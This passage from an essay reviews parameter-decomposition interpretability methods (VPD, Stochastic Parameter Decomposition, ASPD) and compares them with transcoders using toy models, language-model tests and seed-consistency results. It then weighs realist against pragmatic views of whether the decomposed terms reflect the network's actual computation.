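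Their newer method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than a term's frequency of use. A merged term needed at 200 positions has a penalty of 200 × log₂ 201, or about 1,530, while two separate terms needed at 100 positions each have a combined penalty of about 1,332. Besides random factors, VPD also uses the most damaging ones an optimizer can find. The team isn't confident that the frequency penalty is the best choice and says it has no principled general measure of how simple a component is.

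So the terms depend on the objective and the data as well as on the weights. But unlike the orthogonality required by an SVD, the objective rests on assumptions about the network that can turn out to be false, such as the assumption that idle terms can be removed.

### Toy models with known mechanisms

In the network with five features and two units, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* had 20 terms available. Five of them matched the five columns, and the others shrank to almost nothing. The average cosine between a column and its best-matching term was 1.000, and the average ratio of their lengths was 0.993. In a larger version with 40 features and ten units, the averages were 1.000 and 1.010. The results held across random seeds.

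Another version inserts a 2 × 2 identity matrix in the middle of the small network. The method split this matrix into exactly two terms, matching its rank. But the network needs both terms on almost every input, so the objective is equal for this pair and a rotated one. The terms within such a block are therefore not unique, because they can be rotated as in an ordinary matrix decomposition.

A harder model has 100 features and 50 hidden units, and it learns to output x + ReLU(x) for each feature. The method split the input matrix into 100 terms, one per feature, and the output matrix into 50 terms that the network always needs together. This suggests that these 50 terms form one large block. The earlier method from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* split the same output matrix into 100 components, roughly one per feature.

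*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes the earlier result to a badly chosen setting and argues that the new decomposition reproduces the network's computation more cleanly. This is plausible, but the paper also reports initial uncertainty about which answer was right, so this matrix isn't a test with an answer known in advance. Nobody planted the mechanisms in the matrix, and the case for the block rests partly on the method being tested.

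The answer also depends on the weight given to step 5. If the weight is too high, the new method also splits the output matrix into about one term per feature, though the reconstruction gets worse. If the weight is too low, several terms share one feature of the input matrix. Versions of the model that spread the computation over two or three layers gave similar decompositions, but these were sensitive to the seed.

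### A small language model

The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed loses some accuracy when only the important terms remain. The team measured this loss by finding the point in the original training run at which the model had predicted text equally well. With only the important terms, the model performs like the original after 8 to 12 percent of its training. It performs like the original after 27 percent of training when the unimportant terms are randomly rescaled, and after 82 percent when all the rank-one terms are at full strength.

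As a baseline, the team trained transcoders, auxiliary networks with sparse units that imitate a layer's mapping from input to output. Transcoders trained in the usual way raised the model's prediction loss more than VPD did for the same number of active units. When the team trained them on the model's final output, as VPD is, the best ones did better than VPD under the conditions they were trained in. Transcoders that had learned from the original model's activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when they received such activations, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received activations already altered by the transcoders in earlier layers. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in both cases.

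This is a successful prediction under new conditions. It suggests that the transcoders had learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors, which VPD's terms don't do to the same extent. But it tests all the terms together, so it can't show that any single one is right.

An experiment on attention comes closer to testing one term. The team used the weights and the typical sign of each term's response to calculate how strongly pairs of query and key terms interact at different distances in the text. One pair interacted most strongly at short distances in several heads, so it should make those heads attend to recent positions. Removing its query term greatly reduced attention to those positions, and removing any other query term in that layer did not. The chosen term was also the largest, so a strong effect was likely anyway, and the informative part of the prediction was that the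 effect would fall on recent positions.

The team also edited a term that is important after the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon. They changed its output factor by adding a direction that makes the letter "o" more likely, and the model then completed emoticons with "o" more often. They compared this edit with low-rank fine-tuning, which learns a small correction to the weights from examples. Fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit, both near emoticons and elsewhere. Fine-tuning on ten examples had fewer side effects near emoticons but more elsewhere. The team calls the case cherry-picked and the investigation very preliminary.

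The edit shows that the input factor detects emoticons fairly selectively, but not that the original term completed them. Changing a term's output factor is the same as adding a new rank-one matrix with the same input factor, so the edit would have the same effect even if the original term were not part of the right decomposition.

### Larger models and a different constraint

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, also stress that weights alone do not determine the decomposition. They use the network's activations to narrow the choice. In their method, ASPD, a single sparse encoder supplies both the activation features and the switches for the weight terms, so each term can contribute only where its own feature is active. The active terms must reproduce the matrix's output on real inputs.

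Cao and colleagues don't, however, require the terms to add up to the matrix or to be removable in any combination. They tried both requirements and dropped them because the effects were mixed or harmful. Their decomposition is therefore faithful to a matrix's outputs on a sample of inputs, but not necessarily to its weights.

They decomposed one matrix in each of three language models, with 2 billion tokens of training text and an average of 32 active terms per token. They used 24,576 terms for GPT-2 Small and 36,864 for the two larger models. The baselines were VPD and a transcoder, and they show that a transcoder can be read as a decomposition of weights.

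In the intruder test in the table, a language model sees four texts that activate one term and one that activates a different term, and has to pick the odd one out. A random guess is right 20 percent of the time. For the editing test, the team trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output, chose one of its features, and removed the weight terms with the strongest estimated effect on that feature. The score is the change in that feature relative to the changes in other features, divided by the same quantity for randomly chosen terms. A score of 1 means that removing the selected terms was no more specific to the feature than removing random ones.

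| Model | Intruder test: ASPD | Transcoder | VPD | Editing test: ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

VPD's poor scores are hard to reconcile with the earlier study. After ignoring very small importances, Bushnaq and colleagues found that their terms did about as well on an intruder test as ordinary transcoder units. Cao and colleagues applied the same filter, but VPD still scored near chance on the larger models. They suspect that a signal from the final output is too remote to train terms deep inside a large network. But giving VPD a local signal raised its intruder scores only to 0.25 and 0.24 on those models, so the remote signal can't be the whole explanation. The method may not scale, or the settings may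 not have suited these models.

The tests also favor ASPD, since they reward terms that line up with sparse activation features and ASPD's training builds in that link. Its lead over the transcoder in editing Qwen comes mostly from its random terms doing worse than the transcoder's. Before the division by the random baseline, the two methods' scores were almost the same, at 0.053 and 0.050.

In a separate experiment, Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 Small into 442,368 terms and looked for the known circuit that completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. In a head that attends to the repeated name, they found a query term and a key term that contribute strongly to this attention. Removing the pair from the weights largely suppressed this attention. The head's role was known from earlier work, so the expected result was clear. But attention scores are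 sums of such contributions, so removing a large one will almost always lower the score. A harder test would be to predict which of the head's other behaviours survive the removal.

### Do the terms reappear with another seed?

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this for their language model by matching each term in one run to the most similar term in a run with a different seed, then averaging the cosine similarities of the matched pairs.

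| Compared across seeds | Average best cosine |
|---|---|
| VPD, output-side factors | 0.48 |
| VPD, input-side factors | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole rank-one terms | 0.28 |
| VPD, whole rank-one terms before training | 0.01 |
| Single-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
| Single-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 |

The figure of 0.28 is low partly because the cosine between two rank-one terms is the product of the cosines of their factors. Comparing the factors with the transcoders is fairer. Their cosines are about 0.5, which means an angle of about 60 degrees. That is much smaller than chance would give, but too large to call the terms the same. Transcoders trained on the final output agreed even less, so the training method probably explains part of the disagreement.

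If a new seed only mixed terms within fixed blocks, the blocks should match across seeds much better than the individual terms do. Grouping the terms into larger components raised the average match only from 0.28 to 0.32. This is weak evidence against mixing, because the grouping was not carefully tuned. A low average is also compatible with a minority of terms reappearing almost exactly.

A related experiment varied the number of available terms from half to four times the original. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them each time, while the transcoders used more units whenever they had more. The team concludes that VPD doesn't split broad mechanisms into ever narrower ones. They also found that only 2.7 percent of the terms in the smallest run had more than one counterpart in the largest, compared with 57 percent for transcoders. Two terms count as counterparts if their output factors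 have a cosine above 0.5. But two runs can use the same number of terms without using the same terms, and the 2.7 percent may be low partly because many terms had no counterpart at all.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give agreement across seeds. They suggest that a network may have a space of equally good decompositions, all mechanistically faithful, and they consider faithfulness more important than consistency. Cao and colleagues don't compare seeds in their main experiments, so those experiments don't show whether grounding terms in activations makes them more reproducible.

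### Is a term already in the network?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in their 2025 paper on explanatory faithfulness, defend the realist view that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract. If so, how well a proposed explanation fits the network is a matter of fact, and a correct term is part of an explanation that existed before anyone looked for it. On this view, when two runs produce different terms, the terms from at least one run are wrong or incomplete.

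The most serious difficulty for this view is explaining what makes one decomposition the one the network actually uses. Training adjusted the weights to predict text, not to form a sum of separable parts. Researchers supply the preferences for few terms, low rank and rare use. If two decompositions satisfy all these preferences equally well, as the different sets of three products for complex multiplication do for many criteria, the realist has to name a further fact that makes one decomposition wrong.

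Sometimes a term corresponds to a step in the network's computation. A bilinear layer, for example, computes the value of each hidden unit separately, so an analyst can check which products it forms. But a network multiplies by a weight matrix as a whole and never computes that matrix's rank-one terms one by one. A claim about such a term is a claim about what would happen if someone removed or changed it, and several different sets of terms may support equally accurate claims.

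Paulo and Belrose hold the more modest view that sparse autoencoder features are a useful way to divide up activation space. If we apply this view to rank-one terms, two seeds can give different descriptions without either being wrong.

But a description can be useful for every purpose tried so far and still fail at the next one. The transcoders that reproduced the language model best under one condition failed badly under another. The lookup table is also useful, but only on the training data. Someone who relies on an explanation to edit a network needs a reason to expect the explanation to keep working, and the obvious reason is that its terms correspond to what the network computes.

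A pragmatist can answer by counting robustness as part of usefulness. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly suggest requiring robustness only to the removals that people will realistically make, on the inputs they care about. This standard is sensible for a planned edit, but it is less helpful when the explanation is meant to find behaviour that nobody has thought of, because no one can then list the relevant inputs in advance.

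For individual terms in language models, the present evidence fits the pragmatic view better, because the factors agree only loosely across seeds and the successful interventions are few and hand-picked. The realist view would have stronger support if researchers could predict the effects of removing many randomly chosen terms from one run, confirm the predictions on new inputs, and then find the same terms, with the same effects, in a run with a different seed and objective.
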